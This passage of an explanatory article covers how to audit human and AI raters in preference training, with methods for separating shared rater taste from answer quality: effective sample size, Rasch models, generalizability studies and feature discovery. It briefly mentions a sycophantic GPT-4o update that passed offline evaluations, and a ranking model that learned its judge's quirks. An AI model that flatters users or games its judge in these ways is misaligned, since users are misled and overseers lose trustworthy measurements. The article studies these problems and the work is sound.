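The two probabilities are identical for every pair, so the votes can't show whether raters are biased towards bullets or bullets make answers better. Agreement rates, measures of fit and accuracy on held-out votes can't show this either, because they depend only on the votes. More votes would give a better estimate of Q, but wouldn't show how much of Q is taste.

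*BA-DPO* proves a more general result for raters whose tastes differ. Let rater k give the feature a weight w_k. For any number c, we can add c·f to the quality of every answer and subtract c from every rater's weight, because

(q + c·f) + (w_k − c)·f = q + w_k·f

Suppose three raters choose the bulleted version of otherwise equal answers 55%, 60% and 65% of the time. Each row of the table fits those votes equally well.

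| Explanation | Effect of bullets on quality | Rater 1's taste | Rater 2's taste | Rater 3's taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets make no difference | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bullets make answers better | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bullets make answers worse | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In every row, rater 3 likes bullets 0.4 more than rater 1 does. So if overlapping comparisons connect everyone on the panel, the votes show how raters differ. But they don't show the panel's average taste, which is what training passes on to the model.

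In the *BA-DPO* simulation with signed names, ordinary training raised the favoured group's share from about half to at least 96%. Group-DRO, which reweights groups of raters to deal with disagreement, removed only 4% to 18% of this shift. The paper's method removed 81% to 95%, but the researchers had to declare in advance which feature to treat as a bias.

With real raters, there is no known right answer to check their votes against. In the MultiPref dataset, answers at least one and a half times as long as their rivals won about 73% of the time. Some of those wins must reflect better content and others a preference for length, but the votes don't show how many of each. *BA-DPO* describes the choice of how much of the length preference to remove as normative. To make that choice, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel, for instance from people with different tastes.

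### Why hiring more raters may not help

Developers often check a doubtful label by asking another reviewer to confirm it. Suppose a label has a 60% chance of being right, and the developer believes that reviewers approve 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. One approval would then raise the chance to 80%, and three would raise it to 97%. But if the label favours the longer answer and every reviewer likes length, they may approve it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The approvals then carry no information, and the chance is still 60%.

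Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a procedure like this can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label if it treats biased reviewers as independent. They call a check "aliasing" if it would give the same results under two competing explanations. Their alternative keeps both explanations open and can prompt a new label or a final ruling instead of another approval. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it lowered expected loss by about 5% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately.

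The same problem limits what a developer gains from a larger panel. Suppose n raters judge an item, each judgement has variance s², and any two judgements have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(n·s² + n(n − 1)·ρ·s²) / n² = s²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of n_eff independent judgements would have a variance of s²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys:

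n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 40 raters and a ρ of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.2, or 8.8, so the panel is as informative as about 4.5 independent raters. Hiring 400 raters would raise this only to 4.95. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

The 0.2 is an illustration, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people who rate AI answers. Researchers have measured it among AI judges, using tests with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of AI answers in which one was known to be better. It tested ten open-weight judges, made from five models with two prompts each, and three frontier judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok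 4.5.

| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Eleven frontier and open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people carry as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, but the estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

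A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. On one test, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than that of the mixed panel of eleven. But treating every vote as independent evidence can make one system seem significantly better than another when the difference isn't significant. This happened in up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues. The tests measured correlation between the judges' errors, and the correlation between their tastes could be higher or lower.

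Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a bias that evaluators share. Suppose users like bulleted and plain answers equally, but the evaluators' taste leads them to choose bullets 55% of the time. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the developer can't rule out that the evaluators' true rate is 50%. With 10,000, the standard error is about half a point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 56%. The developer is now more certain of the evaluators' rate, but that rate is still 5 points away from what users want.

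### Could strain give raters a shared taste?

Raters might share a taste because they work under the same conditions. Some may also work as content moderators, a job that can involve violent material, heavy workloads and little support. Others may encounter distressing conversations in the rating work itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under strain prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user without reservation, and wait a long time before suggesting next steps. They call the possible effect of strain on ratings "rater state bias".

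The proposal is a hypothesis with an audit plan, and there are no results yet. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has shown that it changes preference data. The hypothesis makes five predictions:

- Raters prefer unconditional validation more strongly the longer they have worked with distressing content.
- Tuned models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
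- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
- When a user is in distress, affected models offer much more validation than practical redirection.
- On prompts between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models tend to offer support.

The planned audit uses 200 prompts: 50 about trauma, 50 about loneliness, 50 neutral questions and 50 borderline safety cases. It collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model. It measures how far into each answer the first validating sentence appears. It also calculates (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings and R is the number that suggest coping strategies, resources or solutions.

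A pilot would apply these measures to three successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B. It could show whether the measures are reliable, but not whether strain on raters caused any differences, since a company might also make its model emotionally expressive on purpose. To test whether strain was the cause, researchers would need raters' work histories or an experiment that varies their working conditions. If the hypothesis is correct, checking whether raters agree could miss the effect, because the ratings of people under the same strain would shift in the same direction.

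### The evaluation can share the taste of the training

Developers normally test a model on examples left out of its training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether the raters' taste affected both sets. If a reward model learns that its raters like long answers, it will predict those raters' new choices more accurately. In *BA-DPO*'s tests on MultiPref, models trained in the ordinary way predicted new choices 9 to 13 percentage points more accurately when one answer was much longer than when the lengths were similar. Some of this gap may exist because the longer answers were better, but all of it raises the model's overall accuracy.

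Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the same concern about strain, which a test set labelled by the same affected raters wouldn't reveal. Using expert raters doesn't remove the risk. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), on AI answers to clinical questions, warns that fluency, formatting or a confident tone can sway experts away from the clinical criteria they are supposed to apply.

The overlap is greater when one team writes the guidelines, the test prompts and the scoring rules. Suppose a team that likes bullets scores answers out of 10 and reserves 2 points for "clear structure". Its graders award those points to 90% of bulleted answers and 40% of plain ones. If training raises the share of bulleted answers from 10% to 45%, as in the earlier example, the average score for structure rises from 0.9 to 1.25. The model appears to have improved by 0.35 points even if the content is only as good as before.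 The total would still rise if the content score fell by 0.3 points.

Research on older language tests provides evidence that the people who design a task can influence both the training and the test material. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 tests for which paid workers had written the questions. The workers picked up patterns from the examples in their instructions and reproduced them in both the training and the test material. This made models look better than they were, and the models struggled with questions that didn't follow the patterns. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that models had learned the habits of individual writers in two of three datasets, and proposed that different people should write the training and test sets. Both studies were about people who write questions, and a rater who only chooses between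 answers leaves fewer traces in the data. But guidelines for raters also contain examples, and raters may learn from them what the guideline writers like.

Commercial developers have had this problem too. The sycophantic GPT-4o update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the goblin habit emerged gradually, without the sudden drop in a test score that often reveals a fault.

With AI judges, a developer can use one model to supply the training scores and another for evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this to keep a model from scoring well by learning its judge's quirks. The researchers suspect that one of their ranking models learned such quirks, including biases about wording, which didn't carry over to the other judge. They acknowledge that the two judges probably learned from some of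 the same web text and share assumptions about society. Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent this overlap. On one test, Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.42 on average between frontier judges from different companies, and at 0.40 between judges from the same company.

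## How can an audit tell a rater's taste from an answer's quality?

An auditor can first use the votes to measure how raters differ from one another, if the developer has kept the right records. Votes alone can't separate a taste that the whole panel shares from the quality of the answers, so the auditor can then look for shared taste with evidence from outside the panel.

### What to record

Each judgement needs to be stored with the rater's code, the time, the version of the instructions the rater saw, and the order of the answers on the screen. Without the order, an auditor can't tell a rater who likes bullet points from one who picks whichever answer is on the left. Without the version, an auditor can mistake a change in the instructions for a change in taste.

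Raters also need to judge some of the same answers. Suppose one rater gives an average score of 5 and another gives 6. If they scored different answers, the first rater may be stricter or may have had worse answers. In a crossed design, every rater judges the same answers, which rules out the second explanation. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five raters per answer, with enough overlap to connect everyone on the panel. If two groups of raters never score the same answers, no statistical model can reliably put their scores on one scale.

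An audit needs only a small set of pairs that every rater judges. If each of 40 raters judges 250 pairs, and 25 of those are the same for everyone, the shared pairs take up a tenth of the work. Each rater should also see a few pairs twice, with the two answers in reversed order the second time, to show which preferences recur. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons would be of little use for such an audit, because only one person judged each of them.

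### Severity, halo, central tendency and drift

Researchers who study exam marking have names for the common ways in which raters distort scores. The examples in the table are invented.

| Effect | What the rater does | Example with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Scores everything lower than other raters do | Gives every answer about tax one point less than colleagues give it |
| Halo | Lets one impression affect the scores for separate qualities | Enjoys a joke and therefore scores the answer higher for accuracy |
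| Central tendency | Avoids the ends of the scale | Gives a dangerous answer 3 out of 7 and an excellent one 5 |
| Drift | Changes standards over time | Rewards emoji in the first week and marks them down in the fourth |

Severity matters when a developer uses scores directly, for instance to decide whether a model passes a threshold, but it largely cancels out when one rater compares two answers. Halo is more closely related to taste, because a rater's liking for one feature can raise scores that are supposed to measure something else.

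Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a pattern that looks like halo in PRISM, the academic dataset about values. Across 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people, raters tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative. Those perceptions had almost no association with the density of numbers and names, the researchers' rough measure of information. This isn't proof of halo, because the longer answers may really have contained more facts, but a developer shouldn't assume that a score for accuracy measures only accuracy.

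### Separating severity from quality

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, estimates the severity of each rater and the quality of each answer together:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the next score down. The other terms are:

- *Ability* comes from exam research, where it describes the student. Here it is the quality of the answer.
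- *Item difficulty* is how hard it is to score well on a particular criterion, such as coherence.
- *Rater severity* is how strict this rater is compared with the others.
- *Step difficulty* is how hard it is to move up from score k−1 to score k. Going from 6 to 7 may take more than going from 4 to 5.

Suppose an answer has an ability of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from 5 to 6 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater of average severity (0), subtracting both difficulties and the severity from the ability leaves 0.5. If that rater gives either 5 or 6, the chance of a 6 is about 62%. For a rater with a severity of 1, the result is −0.5 and the chance falls to about 38%.

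Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings released by OpenAI, in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources. By raw average, the best AI system was one trained on example summaries. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above everything else, including summaries written by people. One of the two received many of its scores from a severe rater who favoured the middle of the scale. The researchers call this a proof of concept. They had to fit the model to each system separately, which makes the comparison between systems less reliable.

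The basic model assumes that a rater is equally strict about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this assumption on AI raters by adding a term for each combination of rater and question. They used a collection of social media comments that thousands of people had already rated on ten questions about hatefulness. This let them keep the values for the comments and questions based on the human ratings, and estimate where nine language models stood relative to human raters.

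All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. But 30 of the 90 added terms differed significantly from zero, so overall strictness didn't fully explain the models' ratings. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, and generally less likely than their overall strictness predicted to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A developer could use the same kind of term to test whether a judge favours answers with headings more than its overall strictness predicts.

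Sachdeva and Boudol also found that models can agree closely even when a rating scale doesn't work. The models agreed well on the question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the estimated steps between its response options were out of order. On a working scale, each step towards "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than the one before. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose a more hateful rating. The study covers one mostly English collection of comments written by people, so these particular biases may not carry over to judging assistants' answers.

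These models also usually assume that a rater's severity stays constant over time, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out. If the time of each judgement was recorded, an auditor can check this by comparing the rater's early and late scores on the shared items.

### A personal weight for each rater

Assistants learn mostly from comparisons, so an auditor also needs a model for pairs. We can extend the Bradley–Terry formula by giving each rater a personal weight on a feature:

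logit P(A preferred) = (q_A − q_B) + (w + u_j)(f_A − f_B)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns a percentage back into a score gap. As before, q is an answer's quality and f is the amount of the feature it contains. The weight w is the panel's average liking for the feature, and u_j is how far rater j's weight is from that average. If w is 0.4, a rater whose total weight on bullets is 0.6 has a u_j of 0.2.

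The spread of u_j shows whether a 55% preference for bullets comes from a slight leaning that all raters share or from a divided panel. If the leaning is shared, every u_j is close to zero, whereas a divided panel has some large positive values and some large negative ones. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, uses one weight per feature for all voters, which can correct a ranking for average taste but can't show this difference. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) uses a more personal version of the formula, which includes each listener's tendency to pick the first or second recording and their view of each voice system.

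The estimates are most useful with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Both versions have the same content, so q_A − q_B is close to zero and the raters' choices depend mainly on the feature. An auditor has to decide which features to vary, though automatic methods can suggest candidates. Even with such pairs, w combines the panel's taste with any real usefulness of the feature.

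Measuring one person's taste takes many comparisons. For a rater whose choices are close to evenly split, the standard error of the personal weight is about 2/√n, where n is the number of counterfactual pairs. The error is 0.2 with 100 pairs, as large as the taste for bullets in the earlier example, and falls to 0.1 with 400 pairs.

Chen and colleagues found that people in PRISM differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate any one person's preference for length well. Information about individuals improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better general model improved them by 1.11 points.

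An auditor can learn something about raters' taste from their specific complaints, even if raters are poor at explaining their choices. Before rating, the participants scored the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, but these scores didn't predict how much they rewarded length. However, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations did give length less weight.

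### Dividing up the variance

A generalizability study measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. If every rater scores every answer, the total variance divides into three parts:

σ²(total) = σ²(answers) + σ²(raters) + σ²(answers × raters)

The first part measures how much the answers' average scores differ. The second measures how much raters differ in severity. The third is the interaction between raters and answers, which is large when raters disagree about which answers are good. It includes random error unless raters score the same answer more than once. Studies can include other sources of variation. For example, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) adds the writing task, which divides the variation in essay scores into seven parts.

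*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses the two standard measures of reliability. For n raters who score every answer, they become

Eρ² = σ²(answers) / (σ²(answers) + σ²(answers × raters)/n)

Φ = σ²(answers) / (σ²(answers) + σ²(raters)/n + σ²(answers × raters)/n)

Eρ² applies when a developer only needs to rank the answers, since a strict rater lowers all their scores equally. Φ applies when the score itself matters. Suppose the three variances are 4, 1 and 3. With one rater, Eρ² is 4/7, or 0.57, and Φ is 4/8, or 0.50. With four raters, Eρ² rises to 0.84 and Φ to 0.80.

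In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), a panel of only three Bangla speakers rated the emojis that eight language models had chosen to sum up each of 290 sentences. Under the usual analysis, which treats the sentences as a sample but the raters as fixed, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When the researchers treated the raters as a sample too, no pair did. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases.

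Personal taste explains part of the raters' disagreement. For each additional emoji, one rater's score rose by 0.33 points on the five-point scale, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's didn't change reliably. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that three raters could never rank the models reliably, however many sentences they judged, because judging more sentences doesn't average out the raters' disagreements about the models. They estimate that 27 raters would be enough. Even 27 may be too few, because the models' average scores differed by less than the raters' disagreements alone would normally produce.

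In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) did a similar analysis of three AI judges that classified 141 answers as safe or unsafe. The interaction between judges and answers accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the judges' instructions for less than 5%. In simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignored the choice of judge, contained the right value only about 80% of the time. A developer would gain more from adding a judge than from refining the instructions.

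A generalizability study still counts a taste that every rater shares as a difference between the answers.

### An audit of twelve AI judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) wrote down predictions and decision rules, then tested AI judges for all these effects. Twelve models from four companies scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, and eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model normally scored every essay three times. Including additional checks, the audit collected 110,571 responses and cost about $460.

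The judges varied widely in severity. On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges correlated similarly with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation would not have known that two candidates' average scores could differ by 219 points. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by no more than 1% of the scale, while the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

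Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer versions of the judges, and severity shifted in every pair, by 19 to 133 points. This resembles drift in a human rater, but a developer can cause it overnight by accepting an update. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time.

Three predictions failed:

- Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Some judges did swap places, but no swap was larger than chance could produce.
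- The best AI judge was supposed to match a trained rater's scores more closely than a second trained rater did. This happened on only one of the four sets of English essays.
- Updates were supposed to shift severity without changing agreement with people, so that ordinary checks would miss them. Agreement changed as well in four of the five comparisons.

A robustness check also failed, because rewording the instructions changed the order of severity among the judges in English, though not much in Portuguese.

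Whether the judges show more halo than human raters remains unsettled. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores for different qualities after removing what the Rasch model could explain. The judges averaged 0.26, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters, which narrowly met the planned standard for more halo. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same qualities, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli ran this second test only after seeing the first result, and the halo estimates for the same human raters changed greatly with the method of calculation. The evidence for a remedy is better, since asking six of the judges to score each quality in a separate request roughly halved their halo.

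The breakdown of score variance is the most useful part of the audit for preference training. Differences between essays and topics made up 60% of the variance, judges' severity 17%, the interaction between judge and essay 14%, and differences between repeated scorings 8%. The interaction could change which of two essays wins a comparison. It may include taste, but also mistakes about content.

Using 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge's average severity reduced the typical error only from 191 to 160 points. Repeating a request made the scores more stable but not much more accurate. The audit covered essays on a single commercial platform. The dated record of the predictions was in Sunkavalli's own files, so outsiders can't fully confirm when the plan was fixed.

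### Comparing developers with outsiders

An auditor can look for a taste that the whole panel shares by giving the same items to people who may not share it. The following example is invented.

Four developers and four outside users each judge the same 200 pairs. In every pair, one answer is playful and the other is plain, with the same content. The developers choose the playful answer 65% of the time on average and the users 48%, a gap of 17 percentage points. Within each group, the individual rates have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the gap is

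8 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 5.7 points

Dividing 17 by 5.7 gives a t of about 3. Eight people and two group averages leave 6 degrees of freedom. If developers and users in general had the same taste, a gap this large would occur about 2.4% of the time.

Someone who likes jokes will choose them repeatedly, so one person's 200 choices give much less information about the group than single choices from 200 people. The audit therefore shouldn't treat the 1,600 judgements as if they came from 1,600 people.

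| What the auditor treats as the sample | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people | 5.7 points | 3 to 31 points |
| 1,600 independent judgements | 2.4 points | 12 to 22 points |

Both calculations show a difference, but the correct one leaves its size very uncertain. Even with unlimited pairs, the standard error would fall only to about 5.1, because most of the spread comes from real differences between people. Doubling each group to eight people would reduce it to 4.

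Ignoring differences between raters can change a study's conclusion. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares readers' preferences for stories by different models. When the researchers drew new random samples of the story pairs but kept the raters fixed, readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o overall in at least 99.9% of the samples. The preference was no longer significant once the analysis also allowed for differences between raters.

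The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for test questions in its publication AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. It recommends mixed models, statistical models that can treat the questions as a sample from a larger set, and tests the approach on 22 language models. NIST's online summary, *New Report*, adds that evaluators should state which kind of accuracy they mean. AI 800-3 doesn't cover human raters, but an auditor must also choose whether to describe these eight people or developers and users in general.

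A gap of 17 points would greatly change the trained model. The developers' 65% corresponds to a weight of 0.62, and the users' 48% to −0.08. With the β of 0.1 from the earlier examples, training on the developers' choices would raise the share of playful answers from 10% to about 98%, while training on the users' choices would cut it to about 5%.

The comparison shows that the developers can't take their own preference as evidence of what users want. It doesn't show which group is right. The developers may have noticed that a light tone makes instructions easier to follow, or they may just enjoy jokes. Agreement between the groups would have been only weak evidence that the preference was harmless, because users and developers can share a taste for answers that don't help.

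### Checking what happens to the user

An auditor can avoid relying on another panel's taste by measuring an outcome, such as whether the user's code ran or the form went through on the first attempt. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) argues that evaluators should use the true outcome wherever there is one, at least for part of the data. In radiology, for example, a biopsy can show whether the doctors who read a scan were right.

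Their reasoning also explains why agreement with people can't replace an outcome. Suppose human labels are right 90% of the time. An AI judge that is always right will agree with them 90% of the time, but so will a judge that is right only 80% of the time if it repeats every human mistake and makes an equal number of its own. A judge that has learned the raters' taste may have a similarly inflated agreement rate, because it makes mistakes on the same answers as they do.

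People can also think better of an assistant that gives them worse results. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse.

To test whether playfulness helps users, a developer could randomly give some users playful answers and others plain ones, then compare how many finish their task. If the success rates are the same, playfulness doesn't make answers more useful for that task. If playful answers lower the success rate, favoring them does harm, even if users enjoy them. If they raise it, playfulness is useful there, even though the preference for it looked like taste.

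The outcome has to measure something other than whether people liked the answer. Thumbs-up clicks and return visits are unsuitable because both looked good for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The developer should also choose the outcome before seeing the results and track it long enough to catch late problems, since a user may finish a form quickly and discover a month later that it was wrong.

Many requests have no outcome that an auditor can check. Nobody can check whether a poem is correct, and a condolence letter succeeds if the people who send and receive it think it does. For subjective tasks like these, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a system against each rater's judgement separately and averaging the results, which keeps minority views in the calculation. The raters should then come from the people the assistant serves, because the developer is trying to satisfy their taste.

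### Outsiders, costs and privacy

It isn't obvious who counts as an outsider. A worker on a data-labelling platform isn't employed by the company but may have spent years learning what AI companies want. Volunteers who enjoy testing chatbots may share the developers' tastes. The best panel depends on what the developer wants to claim. If an assistant is meant for nurses, the panel should consist of nurses who use it, and a panel of programmers from another company would add little.

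Outside groups also differ from one another. In *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) analysed 36,400 safety ratings of conversations with AI. Asian raters detected problems in 39.1% of cases and White raters in 28.7%. These differences may reflect values or experience more than taste, but they show that one outside panel can't represent everyone. In simulations, diverse teams of eight to ten people reached a reliability of over 70%, compared with 62% for smaller, more uniform teams. The teams differed in both size and diversity, so the figures don't show how much diversity contributed.

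Comparing panels takes fairly little work. At two minutes per judgement, the 1,600 judgements in the invented example take about 53 hours. Measuring outcomes takes much more work, because detecting small effects requires many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in task success from 70% to 75%, a developer needs about 1,250 people in each group, and for an improvement from 70% to 72%, about 8,000. Most developers could do this only for a few features that they already suspect.

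The records needed for an audit also reveal private information about the raters. Timestamps show when they work and how often they stop, and written comments may reveal their religion or health. Replacing names with codes offers little protection on a team of four developers, who can easily guess which results belong to whom. The auditor can store the list linking codes to names separately from the ratings, delete it when the audit ends, and publish results only for groups large enough to hide individuals.

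Raters also need to know how the developer will use the results. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme raters for retraining, which makes sense if they misunderstood the scale. But a rater with an unusual personal weight may be the only one on the panel who shares the users' taste. If managers retrain or replace everyone who differs from the average, the next audit will show more agreement, and the panel's shared taste will be harder to detect.

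## How can an audit find what the preference data and the reward model favour?

Many preference datasets contain only prompts, answers and choices, so an auditor can't tell who made each choice or compare raters. The auditor can still look for features that are more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, but needs an experiment to find out whether the reward model responds to those features themselves or to something that usually accompanies them.

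### Testing a list of features

The simplest method starts from a list of features that raters might like. The auditor measures each feature in both answers and checks whether the differences predict the choice. With four features and no separate term for quality, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

logit P(A preferred) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here d₁ could be the difference in length between answers A and B, and d₂, d₃ and d₄ the differences in headings, emoji and apologies. Logistic regression finds the weights that best fit the recorded choices. Each weight shows how well its feature predicts the choice when the other listed features are equal.

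It is important to hold the other features equal because features often occur together. Suppose raters care only about length and choose the longer answer 60% of the time. If the answer with headings is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, it wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%, of the time. Counting wins alone would make it look as if raters like headings, but a regression on both features would give headings a weight of zero.

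*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports simple counts for 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These figures show what a reward model could learn from the data, but they don't separate the effect of lists or jargon from the effect of other features that came with them.

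Rare features are hard to test. If only 2% of 10,000 pairs have one answer that apologises and one that doesn't, the auditor has just 200 useful pairs. The standard error of the weight is then about 2/√200, or 0.14, so a true weight of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed. Testing many features risks false positives. Among 40 features that have no effect, about two will look significant at the usual 5% threshold, so a longer list needs a stricter threshold.

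A program can count headings, but warmth or confidence requires a reader. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, use an AI model to mark which of two answers shows more of a trait, then compare those marks with the raters' choices. Their measure is

strength = κ × relevance

where κ is the agreement between marks and choices beyond what chance would produce, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait favours one answer. If the answer with more emoji wins 70% of the time, κ is 0.4. If emoji distinguish the answers in only a tenth of the pairs, the strength is 0.04.

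In 10,000 conversations from LMArena, structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) had the highest strength scores, ahead of factual correctness (0.11). The toolkit scores each trait separately, so the score for formatting may partly reflect length.

In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same pairs, so an audit can compare them. The strength of verbosity was about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules. A developer who replaced the experts with GPT-4 Turbo to save money would probably get a reward model that favoured long answers more.

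All these methods miss whatever the auditor didn't think to list. For example, a list drawn up before the launch of GPT-5.1 would probably not have included mentions of goblins. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects reward models for five listed features, including length, exclamation marks and bold text, and acknowledges that the correction may not extend to others.

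### Letting the data suggest the features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that needs no list. It works in three steps.

1. **Find how the answers differ.** An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its content and style, and the method subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from a much shorter description. It has 32 features for the whole dataset but uses only about four for each pair, which encourages each feature to capture one recognisable kind of difference. The sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it.
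2. **Put each feature into words.** A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. A second model applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's actual values. If even that match could be due to chance, they drop the feature.
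3. **Test the feature against the choices.** A logistic regression estimates how well the feature predicts the raters' choices between answers of equal length.

The regression in the third step is

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

where z is the value of the feature for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for a general lean towards whichever answer is labelled A. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, in percentage points.

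The first two steps find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the answers differ enough for a choice between them to reveal a preference. These steps don't use the raters' choices. The third step finds expressed preferences, the differences that predict what raters chose.

The preferences a dataset can record depend heavily on the answers raters compare. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to give four diverse replies, and they differed more in content, such as whether they suggested luxury or budget travel. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying anyone to rate them.

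### Do the discovered features mean anything?

The researchers tested the features by using them to predict choices. They scored the predictions by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. The method therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, using about four features per pair.

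The results behind that average vary widely. The features recovered 93% of the advantage on LMArena but only 30% on HH, Anthropic's dataset. If an audit using these 32 features found no sign of taste in HH, that would be weak evidence that there was none, because the features don't capture most of what predicts those raters' choices.

A second test used the written explanations that some Community Alignment raters had given for their choices. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair of responses, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four inactive features picked at random. The explanations are an imperfect standard because people can misreport their reasons, as the choice-blindness experiments showed. Three outside researchers also reviewed 47 of the features that best predicted choices and found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful.

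The method covered seven datasets, and the table gives some of the preferences it found in five of them.

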